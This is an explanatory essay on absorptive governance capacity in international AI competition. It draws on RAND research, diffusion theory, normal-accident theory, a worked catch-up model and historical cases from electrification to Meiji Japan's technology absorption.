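# Absorptive governance capacity in international AI competition

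## What absorptive governance capacity means and where the idea comes from

Absorptive governance capacity is a state's ability to take in a disruptive technology, limit and spread the harms it causes, and keep using it. In debates about international competition over artificial intelligence, people use the idea to argue that this ability can matter more to a country's standing than having the most capable AI systems. Suppose two states are similar in size and wealth, but the first has better AI. The second gets systems of the same quality a year or two later, but it moves displaced workers into new jobs sooner, fixes bad rules faster and keeps more of its public's confidence. On this argument, the second state could gain more from AI over twenty years.

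Neither answer is obvious. The first state might turn its early lead into military or economic advantages that the second never overcomes. But it might also spend much of the twenty years dealing with accidents, strikes and public demands to remove the technology from schools. Much depends on how long the lead lasts and how widely the technology has to spread through the economy before it brings benefits.

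### Terms

Frontier capability means what the most advanced AI systems under a country's control can do. The leader is the state that reaches a given capability first, a follower is a state that reaches it later, and the head start is the time between the leader's first use and the follower's. Net benefit is the gains from AI minus the harm from accidents, misuse and social disruption. In the example above, the first state has the head start, but it is unclear which state will end up with the larger net benefit.

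Most of the argument is based on the view that AI is a general-purpose technology, meaning one that keeps improving, has uses in most sectors and leads to further inventions in them, as electricity did. In a June podcast from RAND (2026), a nonprofit American research organization, the political scientist Michael Mazarr suggested that AI fits this description better than electricity did. Electricity transformed some industries but did not necessarily revolutionize education, whereas AI could be used in almost every social and economic activity. Diffusion is the spread of such a technology into ordinary use across an economy and government. A country can lead in research while most of its firms and ministries still work as they did before.

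State capacity is an older term with a loose and a strict sense. The Niskanen Center's *Good data on good government* contrasts the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who mean a state's ability to achieve its objectives, with scholars who count only specific powers such as taxing, keeping order and providing public goods. The loose sense is the useful one here, meaning a government's ability to carry out whatever policy it chooses. It is narrower than absorptive governance capacity in one important way, because a government with high state capacity can efficiently carry out a bad AI policy.

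### Adopting a technology and managing its harm

"Absorptive governance capacity" is a working label for an idea with no settled name. Hutagalung (2026), in the China Daily opinion article *The next AI frontier is governance, not technology*, calls something very similar "governance velocity", meaning the capacity of institutions to learn, coordinate and adapt as fast as technology and society change. Perry World House's *Bureaucracy and the Future of Global AI Competition* attributes advantage in AI competition to competent bureaucracies, which can set the standards that other countries then follow.

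Writers often merge the ability to adopt AI widely with the ability to manage the harm that adoption causes. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) defines a country's absorptive capacity as its ability to recognize, assimilate, adapt and productively use AI, which covers only adoption. It treats governance capacity as separate, developing at its own speed.

A state can have one of these abilities without the other. It could put AI into every ministry and large firm but do nothing for the people it displaces. Another state could protect existing jobs so thoroughly that little AI comes into use, leaving it few harms to manage but also few gains. So a high adoption rate is weak evidence that a country can handle the consequences. *National Power After AI*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, similarly criticized the assumption that whichever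 side uses AI the most and soonest wins for leaving out the new vulnerabilities, costs and accident risks that come with use. The two abilities are still connected, as the words "keep using it" in the definition imply, because harm that a state fails to manage can stop adoption.

### Social capability and the absorptive capacity of firms

The adoption half has the longer history. Abramovitz (1986), in *Catching Up, Forging Ahead, and Falling Behind*, asked why poorer industrial countries often grow faster than the richest one. Part of the answer is that they gain more from replacing old machines. When a leading country replaces a machine, it gains only the improvements made since it bought that machine. A follower's machines were already out of date when they were installed, so it gains more by replacing them with the best available. On this reasoning, the further behind a country starts,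 the faster it should grow.

Abramovitz checked this against the economist Angus Maddison's figures for output per hour worked in sixteen industrialized countries from 1870 to 1979. Over the whole period, the rank correlation between a country's starting level and its later growth was −0.97, where −1 would mean that the further behind a country started, the faster it grew. The pattern was much less consistent over shorter periods. The correlation was only −0.32 for 1870 to 1890, and it was positive, at +0.48, for 1938 to 1950.

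Countries that were behind therefore had an opportunity, but they did not always take it. To explain which countries could, Abramovitz borrowed the term "social capability" from Kazushi Ohkawa and Henry Rosovsky, two economists who had studied Japan's growth. It covers a population's technical competence and the political, commercial, industrial and financial institutions that put technology to use. A country has the strongest potential for rapid growth when it is "technologically backward but socially advanced". The sixteen countries are an awkward sample for testing this because all of them had industrialized by the end of the period. The sample omits the states that never caught up, where a lack of social capability ought to be clearest.

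Two of Abramovitz's other points apply directly to AI. Institutions that suit one technology very well may adapt badly to the next, so a country that did well out of the internet may struggle with AI. Social capability can also grow as a country gains experience, so a follower may overtake the leader. However, Abramovitz admitted that "no one knows just what [social capability] means or how to measure it" and offered years of education as a rough measure of part of it.

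Four years later the same idea appeared in the study of companies. Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, defined a firm's absorptive capacity as its ability to recognize the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it to commercial ends. They argued that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows. For example, they cited research in which students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students who started with LISP. Similarly, a firm's own research produces inventions and also helps it understand other people's inventions. A firm that doesn't invest in research early may later fail to recognize valuable inventions made elsewhere.

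For countries, this complicates the contrast between having the best AI and absorbing AI. If understanding a technology takes experience of working on it, a follower cannot simply let others pay for the research and then buy the result. It may need to do some work near the frontier itself to absorb AI. Cohen and Levinthal also doubted that a firm should rely on one central gatekeeper for outside knowledge when technology is changing quickly and unpredictably, because nobody can know in advance which part of the firm will need that knowledge. A government that routes everything about AI through a single office seems to run the same risk.

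Applying the idea to countries instead of firms raises new difficulties. A firm has managers and a commercial purpose, while the citizens of a country disagree about what AI is for. Tran (2026), in *Who Can Change Course?*, reviewed 72 works on AI sovereignty and institutional learning and pointed out that delay, which looks like failure in a firm, can protect legitimate interests in a country. Tran also distinguished having AI resources from being able to use them. A model hosted at home may depend on foreign chips and updates, and a regulator may have strong legal powers but too few qualified staff to use them.

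### RAND's work on national advantage

The claim that such qualities decide contests between great powers comes mainly from a line of research at RAND. Mazarr (2022), in *The Sources of Societal Competitiveness*, summarized a 15-month study for the Office of Net Assessment, the Pentagon's in-house think tank, on what makes a society competitive over the long run. As Mazarr explained in an interview with the Niskanen Center, the researchers read comparative histories of national rise and decline, prepared twelve case studies running from ancient Rome to the present United States with the help of outside historians, and then looked for recent empirical research on each factor they had found. They ended with seven characteristics:

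- national ambition and will, including the drive to push forward science and technology
- a unified national identity that encourages effort and sacrifice for the common good
- shared opportunity, so that a society draws talent from as many of its people as possible
- an active state
- effective institutions, whether economic, social, political or military
- a learning and adapting society, curious and open to change
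- diversity and pluralism, which let many different groups and levels of government take the initiative

Advanced technology is not on the list. Mazarr regards innovation, growth and military strength as outcomes that these qualities tend to produce. The method is qualitative and does not use an index, and Mazarr called the final selection "somewhat subjective".

Mazarr, Dale-Huang and Sargent (2024) then asked, in *The Emerging Competitive Paradigm*, whether what a nation needs in order to succeed changes over time. They used "competitive paradigm" for the economic, technological, military and social conditions that determine those needs in a given era. The Soviet Union, for example, grew quickly in the age of heavy industry but could not keep pace in the age of computers. They proposed that every paradigm makes two basic demands of a nation, which are leadership in the era's sources of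 economic value and a social contract (the implicit bargain over rights, benefits and mutual obligations) that people accept as valid.

Looking ahead to roughly 2050, Mazarr and colleagues expected a "governance revolution", in which advantage would depend more on repairing institutions and public legitimacy than on rapid progress in fields such as AI and biotechnology. They used "governance" to include problem-solving by companies and private associations as well as by the state. They held that a nation would still have to keep up with technology to compete.

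The cases Mazarr and colleagues studied show some limits to their theory. The Netherlands, the Nordic countries, South Korea and Singapore all fit the modern era well but are too small to rival the great powers. Russia defeated Napoleon in 1812 although France was far better aligned with the science and industry of the day. Mazarr and colleagues called their result "a hypothesis, not a definitive finding", and they could not establish how strong a social contract a nation needs to flourish.

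*Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) brought AI to the center of this work. It called AI a "sorting mechanism in geopolitics" and said the gains would come from applying it to thousands of tasks in business, government, education and the military. Mazarr gave the fullest statement of the idea in RAND's *A New Age of Nations* (January 2026), arguing that success in the AI era is a social challenge and not strictly a technological one. RAND's newsletter *AI and Global Power* (2026) lists the steps he recommended to the United States, which include building AI competence in the public sector, spreading AI skills through society, cutting bureaucracy and supporting uses of AI that widen opportunity.

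The thesis rests on the idea that AI can strengthen or weaken each of the seven characteristics. Mazarr gave examples in the RAND podcast. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to leading American ones, the news increased national pride and ambition in China. But people who let AI do their thinking for them, or who expect it to take their jobs, may lose ambition. Shared opportunity could grow or shrink, depending on whether AI makes workers more capable or replaces them. Mazarr thinks the outcome depends on choices that societies have barely begun to discuss, and that good answers are more likely to come from many local experiments than from one federal law.

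The main support for this view comes from history. Mazarr points out that French scientists advanced industrial-era technology as much as British ones did, yet Britain led the Industrial Revolution, helped by private capital, networks of engineers and then 50 to 75 years of reform to working conditions and politics. Mazarr doubts that AI will allow so much time. If it doesn't, a state that can reform quickly has a rarer and more valuable ability than Victorian Britain had. But reform of any kind might also come too late to affect the result. The RAND papers also share an author and a set of case studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent findings would be.

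### Three components

The seven characteristics describe whole societies and are too broad to test against AI in particular. Three narrower abilities carry most of the argument.

Labor transition is the movement of displaced workers into other work or out of work, and the support they get meanwhile. It affects output directly, since an economy gains little from a machine that replaces a worker who then finds no other work. Abramovitz listed shifts of workers between occupations, industries and places among the conditions that determine how fast countries catch up, and named established relations between employers and employees as a possible obstacle. A country could waste a technical lead if displaced workers find no new jobs and turn against further adoption.

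Regulatory agility is the speed and accuracy with which a state makes, corrects and withdraws rules as evidence arrives. Accuracy is part of the definition because a state gains nothing by making bad rules quickly. Correction also requires both authority and a practical alternative. Tran illustrated this with two imaginary hospitals that keep using faulty AI systems they have bought. In the first, a committee can order the system's suspension, but the hospital has no safe way to work without it. The second could easily switch to a different system, but nobody there has a duty to consider a well-founded complaint.

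Institutional trust is the public's belief that government and other institutions act competently and in the public interest. Low trust limits what a state can achieve with the other two abilities, because people who distrust the government may refuse retraining schemes and ignore safety assurances, however good these are. Mazarr observed in the RAND podcast that most people find AI far more mysterious than their ancestors found a railway engine, and that it is arriving in societies where trust is already low. When universities in California tried to require students to use AI, some students objected on principle.

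### Rival views

There are four competing positions on how much absorptive governance capacity matters. The first is that AI capability decides the competition. According to RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race*, American national security circles see the contest as a sprint that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (a system about as able as people at most mental work) will win within a few years. If they are right, a country that is behind has little time to benefit from having better institutions.

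The second view is that diffusion decides the competition. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the country that spreads a general-purpose technology most widely gains most from it. He argues that this spread depends on skill infrastructure, his term for the education, training and professional bodies that widen the pool of people able to apply the technology. The RAND paper's "diffusion marathon", its alternative to the sprint, also fits this view. Supporters focus on the adoption half of absorptive governance capacity and say less about harm.

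People who think absorption decides international AI competition, including Mazarr and Jackson, give equal weight to managing harm. Jackson argues in a July 2026 analysis for RAND that a country that adopts advanced AI later but handles its risks better could accumulate more net benefit and overtake the early mover.

The last view is that absorptive governance capacity is only wealth under another name. Rich countries tend to have more schooling, better-staffed regulators and more money for the unemployed, so they would score well on any measure of absorption, and they would probably benefit from AI even if absorption made no difference. Abramovitz's use of education as a proxy for social capability is open to this objection. To answer it, the idea's defenders would need to find countries with similar incomes that handled the same disruption differently and had different outcomes.

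## How managing disruption can offset a head start in AI

A lead in AI research raises a country's output or military strength only after its firms and government agencies get the leading systems, start using them and reorganize their work around them. The country also has to bear the harm from whatever goes wrong. A follower can gain ground at any of these steps, but the argument that it can overtake the leader by managing disruption better is mostly about that harm.

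### From a technical lead to national power

A government may lack access to the best AI even when a domestic company makes it. Kahl and Mitre observe in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* that American national security agencies do not get early access to the latest models. They also say China's best models are only months behind American ones, so a country that is behind may not have to wait long for similar systems.

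Once AI is available, firms still have to adopt it. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reported that about 18% of American firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025, although about 41% of individuals were using generative AI for work. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that a higher share, 69% of firms, used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only an hour and a half a week. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) calls American adoption "widespread but shallow".

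Adopting AI brings little if the rest of the work stays the same. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied records of 300 million work events at 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools made coding more productive, but software output did not rise to match. With AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, the bottleneck was code review. Reviews took longer, and a larger share of changes needed revision. In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use its Claude models said the most valuable uses often involved reorganizing roles and workplaces. Most companies don't seem to have done this yet. Executives told Peck (2026), in *AI's anti-change agents*, that businesses are spending billions of dollars on AI tools for their workers but mostly haven't worked out what to do next.

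AI has had little effect on output so far. Nine in ten executives in the four-country survey reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, a summary of the same survey, puts the average productivity gain at 0.29%. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by a further 1.4% over the next three years. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, also found small effects on national productivity, and they think the recent rise in American productivity growth is mostly due to causes that predate generative AI.

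In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman ran the Federal Reserve's main economic model with and without the extra spending on data centers and their equipment. By the third quarter of 2026, this spending was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but it had raised GDP by only about 0.3% because most of the equipment is imported, and imports do not add to American GDP. The accompanying stock market boom brought the total increase to about 0.6%.

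These figures measure the effects of building data centers and owning AI shares. They leave out any gains from using AI, and Furman calls the early signs of those gains "debatable and not large". Furman also stresses that the figures come from a single model. Still, they show that a country can lead the world in AI investment while much of the immediate income goes to the countries that make the equipment.

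Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, projects that the United States will spend about $10.3 trillion on the buildout between 2025 and 2032, or roughly 3.6% of GDP a year. A follower needs data centers too, but it may avoid much of the cost of reaching the frontier first.

Kahl and Mitre argue that the United States has difficulty turning commercial AI into military capability because its procurement is slow and its government culture resists change. They think China has a structural advantage here because its government requires civilian and military industry to work together. A country could therefore have the best models and still be slower than a rival to put them to military use.

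### Why some accidents may be unavoidable

*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) gives the most developed argument that AI will cause a lot of harm. The argument relies on Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents".

In Perrow's theory, any part of a system can fail, including its operators and safety devices. In a complex system, two or more small failures can interact in a way that nobody foresaw. If the system is also tightly coupled, its processes run fast and people cannot pause them or isolate the failed parts, so the trouble spreads before anyone understands it. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, four failures interacted and over half of the reactor core melted. The operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. A university is also complex, but it has plenty of slack. Someone can stand in for an absent teacher, and a dean can reverse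 a bad decision.

Jackson argues that AI fits the dangerous case because agents act quickly and sometimes unpredictably, and firms are adding them to systems that are already complex and tightly coupled. Jackson therefore expects damaging incidents to continue even if developers try hard to prevent them.

The theory supports this conclusion less than it first seems to. A "normal" accident is one that follows from the way the system works, and such accidents can be very rare. Perrow's encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* attributes the great majority of accidents to preventable failures of single components, and it excludes Chernobyl, Bhopal and the *Challenger* space shuttle from the category of normal accidents. According to the same entry, almost all the systems that started out complex and tightly coupled have become less so.

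Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) go further in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, arguing that risk depends on the design of the particular system. Perrow's view of which industries are dangerous implies that aircraft and nuclear weapons should have high accident rates, but commercial flying is remarkably safe, and no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident when they wrote. Air traffic control is safe because its designers divided the sky into sectors and keep aircraft far apart, which gives controllers time to correct a mistake.

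This criticism weakens the claim that AI accidents are inevitable but supports the claim that governance matters. If accident rates depended only on the technology, every country using the same AI would suffer the same harm. Jackson's argument holds only if accidents are common enough to matter and controllable enough for some states to do better than others.

Racing for the lead could itself increase the harm the leader suffers from AI accidents. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that organizations under competitive pressure gradually come to treat warning signs as normal, and that AI companies are already doing so. One of their historical cases suggests that followers are also at risk. When its rival Airbus announced the A320neo, Boeing responded by modifying its old 737 because that was faster and cheaper than designing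 a new aircraft. Two of the modified planes crashed. So a country behind in AI may suffer less harm from accidents if it uses the delay to prepare, but it could suffer more if it rushes to catch up.

### Jackson's five races and four scenarios

Building on earlier work by Kahl and Mitre, Jackson describes AI competition as five related races. States compete to develop the most advanced AI, to use it throughout their economies, to supply AI infrastructure to the rest of the world and to apply it to military and intelligence work. The fifth is a race to the bottom on safety, which they should avoid. The first state to reach the most advanced AI receives the benefits over time rather than all at once, and it also bears continuing costs. For Jackson, the winner is the state with the largest net benefit over time.

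Four scenarios for the world as a whole assume the same large benefits and differ only in their costs:

| Scenario | What goes wrong | Overall result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Occasional small incidents, mostly affecting one firm | Large net benefit |
| 2 | Larger or more frequent incidents, with some unrest over jobs | Small net benefit |
| 3 | Frequent major disruption that spreads between firms and perhaps countries | Small net cost |
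| 4 | Near-catastrophic damage around the world | Large net cost |

Jackson then draws a graph of the two middle scenarios. In both, a leader starts using advanced AI first, and a runner-up gets it later but has 5% lower costs. In scenario 2, the runner-up's total net benefit eventually passes the leader's. In scenario 3, the leader loses a little every year, while the 5% saving is just enough to give the runner-up a small yearly gain.

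Fairly ordinary measures could reduce the disruption. Jackson suggests limiting how many orders an agent can place in an hour, keeping manual ways to run power and communications systems, and making it possible to shut down one faulty AI system without turning off a whole data center. Jackson also includes programs for displaced workers, since unrest over lost jobs is part of the disruption. A follower can learn from what did and didn't work for the leader.

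### How long it takes to catch up

Jackson's graph is notional and does not show how many years catching up would take. The arithmetic below is an illustration with invented numbers and does not come from Jackson's paper.

Suppose both states get a yearly benefit b from AI. The leader pays a yearly cost c, and the follower pays kc, where k is 0.95 if its costs are 5% lower. The follower starts T years late. After t years the leader's total is (b − c)t and the follower's is (b − kc)(t − T). The two totals are equal when

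t = T(b − kc) / ((1 − k)c)

The numerator is the net benefit the follower missed by starting late, and the denominator is the amount it gains on the leader each year.

Let b be 100 and the head start three years. If the leader's costs are 90, it keeps 10 a year and the follower keeps 14.5. The follower catches up about 9.7 years after the leader started. If the costs are only 20, the leader keeps 80 and the follower 81, and catching up takes 243 years. (If the leader's costs are above 100, it loses money every year, so a follower that has not even started yet is already ahead.)

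The same 5% advantage can therefore be decisive or almost worthless, depending on how much of the benefit the costs cancel out. Jackson says the costs of incidents have been relatively modest so far, which is closest to scenario 1. If that continues, better accident management alone would rarely overcome a three-year head start. The argument holds only if costs are much higher than those incidents have caused to date, whether from worse accidents or from wider disruption such as unemployment.

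Growth makes catching up harder still. Suppose benefits and costs both grow at a continuous rate g, starting from the day each state adopts AI. The follower then has three fewer years of growth than the leader. With costs of 90, the follower's net benefit is 45% higher than the leader's was at the same stage. At 5% growth it catches up after about 12 years, and at 10% after 18. If g exceeds ln(1.45)/3, or about 12% a year, it never catches up. With costs of 20, the limit is only about 0.4% a year.

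That limit applies only if the follower starts at the level where the leader started. But a country that first buys AI three years late can buy current AI. If it starts at the leader's current level of benefits and costs, its yearly net benefit is 45% higher than the leader's from the start, and the limit disappears. It catches up after 8.4 years at 5% growth and after 6.5 years at 20%. In this case, faster growth helps the follower because it makes the leader's early years a smaller part of the total.

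The truth is probably somewhere between these two cases. A late adopter can buy current software but still lacks the leader's three years of experience in reorganizing work. If its firms start out effectively one year behind the leader's, the late adopter can still catch up as long as growth stays below about 37% a year. Catching up therefore depends a lot on how quickly a country's firms and agencies can learn to use new systems.

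### Testing the assumptions

Small changes to the assumptions make a large difference to when the follower catches up. Each row below changes one assumption in the version without growth and gives the catch-up time in years, counted from the leader's start.

| Change | Leader's costs start at 90 | Leader's costs start at 20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.7 | 243 |
| Head start of six months | 1.6 | 40.5 |
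| Follower's costs 25% lower instead of 5% | 4.3 | 51 |
| Follower's benefits 5% higher | 6.2 | 43 |
| Follower's benefits 5% lower | Never | Never |
| Both states' costs fall by 5% a year | 23 | Never |
| Leader's accidents cost the follower 10% of c a year while it waits | 15.7 | 249 |
| Leader has a development debt of 20 | 5.2 | 223 |

Jackson holds costs constant for simplicity. Perrow observed that dangerous systems usually become safer, which suggests that costs might fall. Falling costs would hurt the follower even if it benefits fully from the safer technology, because its 5% saving would apply to a shrinking amount. If costs start at 90 and fall faster than about 7% a year, the follower never catches up. Costs could also rise as states use AI in more critical systems, which would strengthen Jackson's argument. Perrow noted that the number and scale of risky systems had grown even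 as individual ones became safer.

The assumption of equal benefits is harder to defend. Many safety measures add slack, which is often inefficient. Perrow mentioned Canadian nuclear reactors that were reportedly safer than American ones but far less efficient. Jackson acknowledges a similar problem with AI, because some of its most valuable uses depend on the speed and close connections that make accidents hard to contain. The follower's advantage disappears if its safety measures reduce its benefits by 4.5% when costs are 90, or by 1% when costs are 20.

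The effect also works in the other direction. When costs are low, a follower that gets 5% more benefit from AI catches up in 43 years instead of 243, though 43 years is still a very long time. A state then gains much more from using AI well than from reducing accidents, so the ability to reorganize hospitals, factories and ministries around AI would matter more than emergency planning.

The model also assumes that the leader doesn't use its lead to hold others back. Catch-up time is proportional to the head start, so if the leader doubles its head start by delaying followers, they take twice as long to catch up. Kahl and Mitre say export controls on advanced chips have helped preserve the American lead, and they recommend strict enforcement. Jackson expects other states to have strong incentives to break a monopoly, and sets aside the possibility that they would try to sabotage the leader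 if they couldn't break it. If an early lead produces advantages that keep growing, even a very well-governed follower may never catch up.

Adding up net benefits over many years also hides the importance of timing. In the version with costs of 90, the leader is ahead for almost ten years. If a war or a major negotiation happens in year five, the prospect of a higher total in year fifteen won't help the follower much.

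Finally, the basic formula assumes that each country's costs fall only within its own borders. In 2024 a faulty update from the American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers in many countries. Jackson cites estimates of more than $5 billion in losses for American firms and about $13 billion worldwide, so perhaps more than half of the damage happened abroad. A follower could lose money from the leader's accidents before it gains any benefits of its own, and Jackson notes that it would then have to make up this loss before coming out ahead.

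Spillovers also affect which precautions give a country an advantage. A state that prevents an accident at home that would have spread abroad protects its rivals as well as itself, but if it builds power grids and payment systems that keep working when someone else's AI fails, most of the benefit stays at home. A government that cares only about its relative position therefore has more reason to protect itself from accidents than to prevent them, even where prevention would take fewer of the world's resources.

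## What past general-purpose technologies show about inventing and absorbing

In past competitions over new technologies, the countries that made the famous breakthroughs did not always gain the most from them. Jeffrey Ding's book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) is the most detailed attempt to explain why, and it gives the historical basis for his views on diffusion and skill infrastructure. His cases are good evidence that absorption can matter more than invention, but they cover only part of absorptive governance capacity.

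### Two theories of technology and national power

Ding argues against leading-sector theory, a long-established account in international relations which holds that a country rises by dominating a few new, fast-growing industries. In an interview with The Wire China, Ding compared such a country to a company that has invented a new smartphone. For a short time nobody else can make the product, so the company earns monopoly profits and can reinvest them. The advantage fades once other companies bring out their own smartphones.

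Diffusion theory is about the stage that follows what Ding calls invention (the first breakthrough) and innovation (the first practical use). He accepts that innovation may matter most for something like a new drug. But a general-purpose technology has its full effect only after many industries have changed their equipment and methods to suit it, so the first country to use it may not gain much initially.

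The theories make different predictions about what a country's rise should look like:

| | Leading sectors | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| When the gains arrive | Soon after the breakthrough | Decades later |
| What the rising country does better | Inventing and selling new products | Spreading the technology into ordinary use |
| Where growth occurs | In a few new industries | Across many industries, old and new |
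| Which institutions help | Top research centers and elite experts | Broad technical training and close links between universities and firms |

A country that led in both invention and diffusion would fit either theory, so knowing which country won isn't enough to tell the theories apart. Ding therefore examines when productivity rose in each case, in which industries, and what the winning country was better at. He also considers other explanations, such as foreign threats and differences between national types of capitalism. He measures economic leadership by both size and efficiency, which rules out rich but small countries.

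In the three main cases, Britain became the leading industrial economy between about 1780 and 1840, the United States overtook it between 1870 and 1914, and Japan seemed likely to overtake the United States in the 1980s but never did. Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025) reviewed Ding's book in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, and Ding replied. Two of the reviewers, Wei and Solingen, think the Japanese case is especially useful. Japan dominated the kind of industries that are decisive in leading-sector theory, so by that theory it should have taken the lead. A study of only successful countries would have missed this failed prediction.

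Ding's question is narrower than his book's title suggests. He examines how technology, if it was the main cause, produced Britain's economic lead. He told ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, that the book does not try to explain fully why Britain became a great power.

### Germany, the United States and the slow spread of electricity

The United States replaced Britain as the most productive large economy, even though it was far from the scientific frontier in 1913. That year, German firms made over 85% of the world's dyestuffs, which were among the most advanced products of the new chemical industry. If leading sectors had decided the outcome, Germany should have replaced Britain.

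Ding attributes this mainly to interchangeable manufacturing. Better machine tools let factories cut wood and metal so precisely that a part made for one rifle would fit any other rifle of the same model. The owner of a broken rifle could then buy a new part instead of a new rifle. American manufacturers used the same method for sewing machines, bicycles and many other goods. Between 1850 and 1910, the number of machine-tool users in the United States rose from 95,000 to almost 1.5 million. The population only about quadrupled, so most of the increase came from wider use of the tools.

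All these users needed training. In *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, an interview with Schneider, Ding gave part of the credit to the land-grant universities, which the federal government had endowed with public land. They taught practical mechanical engineering all over the country, while other countries had the best research centers. American engineers also had closer links with entrepreneurs. Germany was highly educated and had excellent scientists, so a general measure of education would probably miss this difference. On Ding's account, the advantage came from producing many ordinary engineers who worked on the problems manufacturers actually had.

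The same gap appeared in electricity. Germany had some of the world's largest electrical firms, but in 1912 the United States produced more than twice as much electricity per head. Even so, most American factories had yet to see the main benefits. The economic historian Paul David documented this delay in a 1990 paper on the dynamo. Buteau's *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats* reports his finding that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical drive in American factories in 1899, almost two decades after the first central power stations opened. That share reached half about forty years after the start of the electrical age.

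Rebuilding the factories was the slow part. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a system of shafts and belts, and every machine had to stand where a belt could reach it. When owners first switched to electricity, they usually replaced the engine and kept the shafts. Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983) described how manufacturers moved from this arrangement to a separate motor on each machine between 1880 and 1930. Separate motors used less energy and, more importantly, let factories produce more with the same labor and capital. David, quoted in Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, explained that replacing factories that still worked was unprofitable.

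Electricity, the standard example of a general-purpose technology, supports Ding's claim about timing much better than his claim about who became the leading power. Productivity growth in American manufacturing accelerated after the First World War, and in 13 of the 14 major industry groups it was faster between 1919 and 1929 than in the previous decade. Diffusion theory predicts such late gains across many industries. But they came too late to explain how the United States overtook Britain before 1914, so Ding has to rely on machine tools to explain that.

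It is also unclear how reliably electricity raised productivity elsewhere. Ristuccia and Solomou (2014), in *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?*, compared electricity's use in manufacturing in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan. They found no general boost to productivity, and the gains differed widely between countries. This is evidence against the view that the spread of a general-purpose technology automatically brings faster growth. It fits better with the view that countries differ in their ability to absorb a technology, but the differences could also have come from their mix of industries or the age of their factories.

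### Britain before 1840 and Japan's failed challenge

In explaining the first industrial revolution, Ding puts more weight on cheap iron and the machines British firms made from it than on cotton textiles, the period's best-known industry. These machines gradually spread through the whole economy. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony?* (2024), a favorable review of Ding's book, British productivity and industrial output began to rise dramatically only decades after the first spinning machines were invented. Ding thinks Britain's advantage over France and the Netherlands came less from famous inventors such as James Watt than from having more mechanics and machinists who could put iron machinery to work in different industries. Some of these workers learned at mechanics' institutes, which held evening lectures.

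Japan's challenge to the United States was serious. In the first half of the 1990s, its GDP per head reached about 85% of the American level, and its total GDP reached 71%. Japanese companies led the world in consumer electronics and in important semiconductor components, but the rest of Japan's economy adopted computers much more slowly than the American economy did. Ding blames a shortage of software engineers. Japan had excellent centers at certain universities, but many more universities trained programmers in the United States, which also attracted them from abroad. He accepts that Japan's fiscal and monetary policies also contributed to its slowdown.

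Kang, another of the reviewers in Drezner and colleagues, doubts that computers were Japan's main problem. Japan had far fewer people than the United States, so it would have needed much higher output per person to match the American economy. Ding replies that he measures efficiency as well as size, and that Japan came close enough on a combined measure to be a real rival.

Kang also argues that Japan was unwilling to make the economic reforms it needed. Its economy grew by only 0.97% a year between 1990 and 2019. At 3% a year, it would have reached about $11 trillion instead of $6.2 trillion. If Kang is right, the case gives less support to Ding's theory about skills. But it could still support the broader idea of absorptive governance capacity, because Japan would have wasted a strong technical position by failing to correct its policies.

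### How Meiji Japan learned to use foreign technology

Japan had been much better at absorbing technology a century earlier. The government that took power in the Meiji Restoration of 1868 made it policy to learn from the West. *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution* (Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein, 2025) examines how it did this and whether it worked. Manufactured goods made up about a quarter of Japanese exports until 1883. By 1896 the share had risen to around 60%, where it stayed until the Second World War.

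The first difficulty was language. Juhász and colleagues searched library catalogs for technical books in 33 languages and found that 84% were in English, French, German or Italian in 1870. Someone who read only Arabic had 71 to choose from. Japanese readers were not much better off, and translation was hard because Japanese had no words for things like the railroad or the telegraph. Translators also had to agree on a new word for each thing, or readers could not follow a subject from one book to the next.

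The government had begun this work before 1868. After American warships arrived in 1853, it set up an Institute of Barbarian Books to produce English–Japanese dictionaries. The first came out in 1862, and a much larger one with more technical terms followed in 1871. Translators built new words from Chinese characters that educated Japanese already knew. For example, they translated "telegraph" as *denshin*, which combines the characters for "electric" and "message".

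Private publishers in Japan had little reason to pay for technical translations, because a competitor could paraphrase the result and sell it, so the state paid for most of them. Juhász and colleagues tried to identify everyone who translated a technical book between 1870 and 1885, and 74% of those they found were government employees. The number of technical books in Japan's national library rose from 706 in 1880 to 2,823 in 1890. By then Japanese had more technical books than any other language except English and French.

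Books were useful only to people who could understand them. Japan's government made elementary school compulsory in 1872, and by 1890 about 91% of boys and 72% of girls attended. It also hired 2,400 foreigners as instructors and advisers, since some skills are very hard to learn from a manual. A land tax reform in 1873 helped pay for this. By 1884 Japan was collecting about eight times as much tax per head as China. Education alone took 11% of the Japanese budget in 1880, so similar spending per head would have used nearly all of China's revenue.

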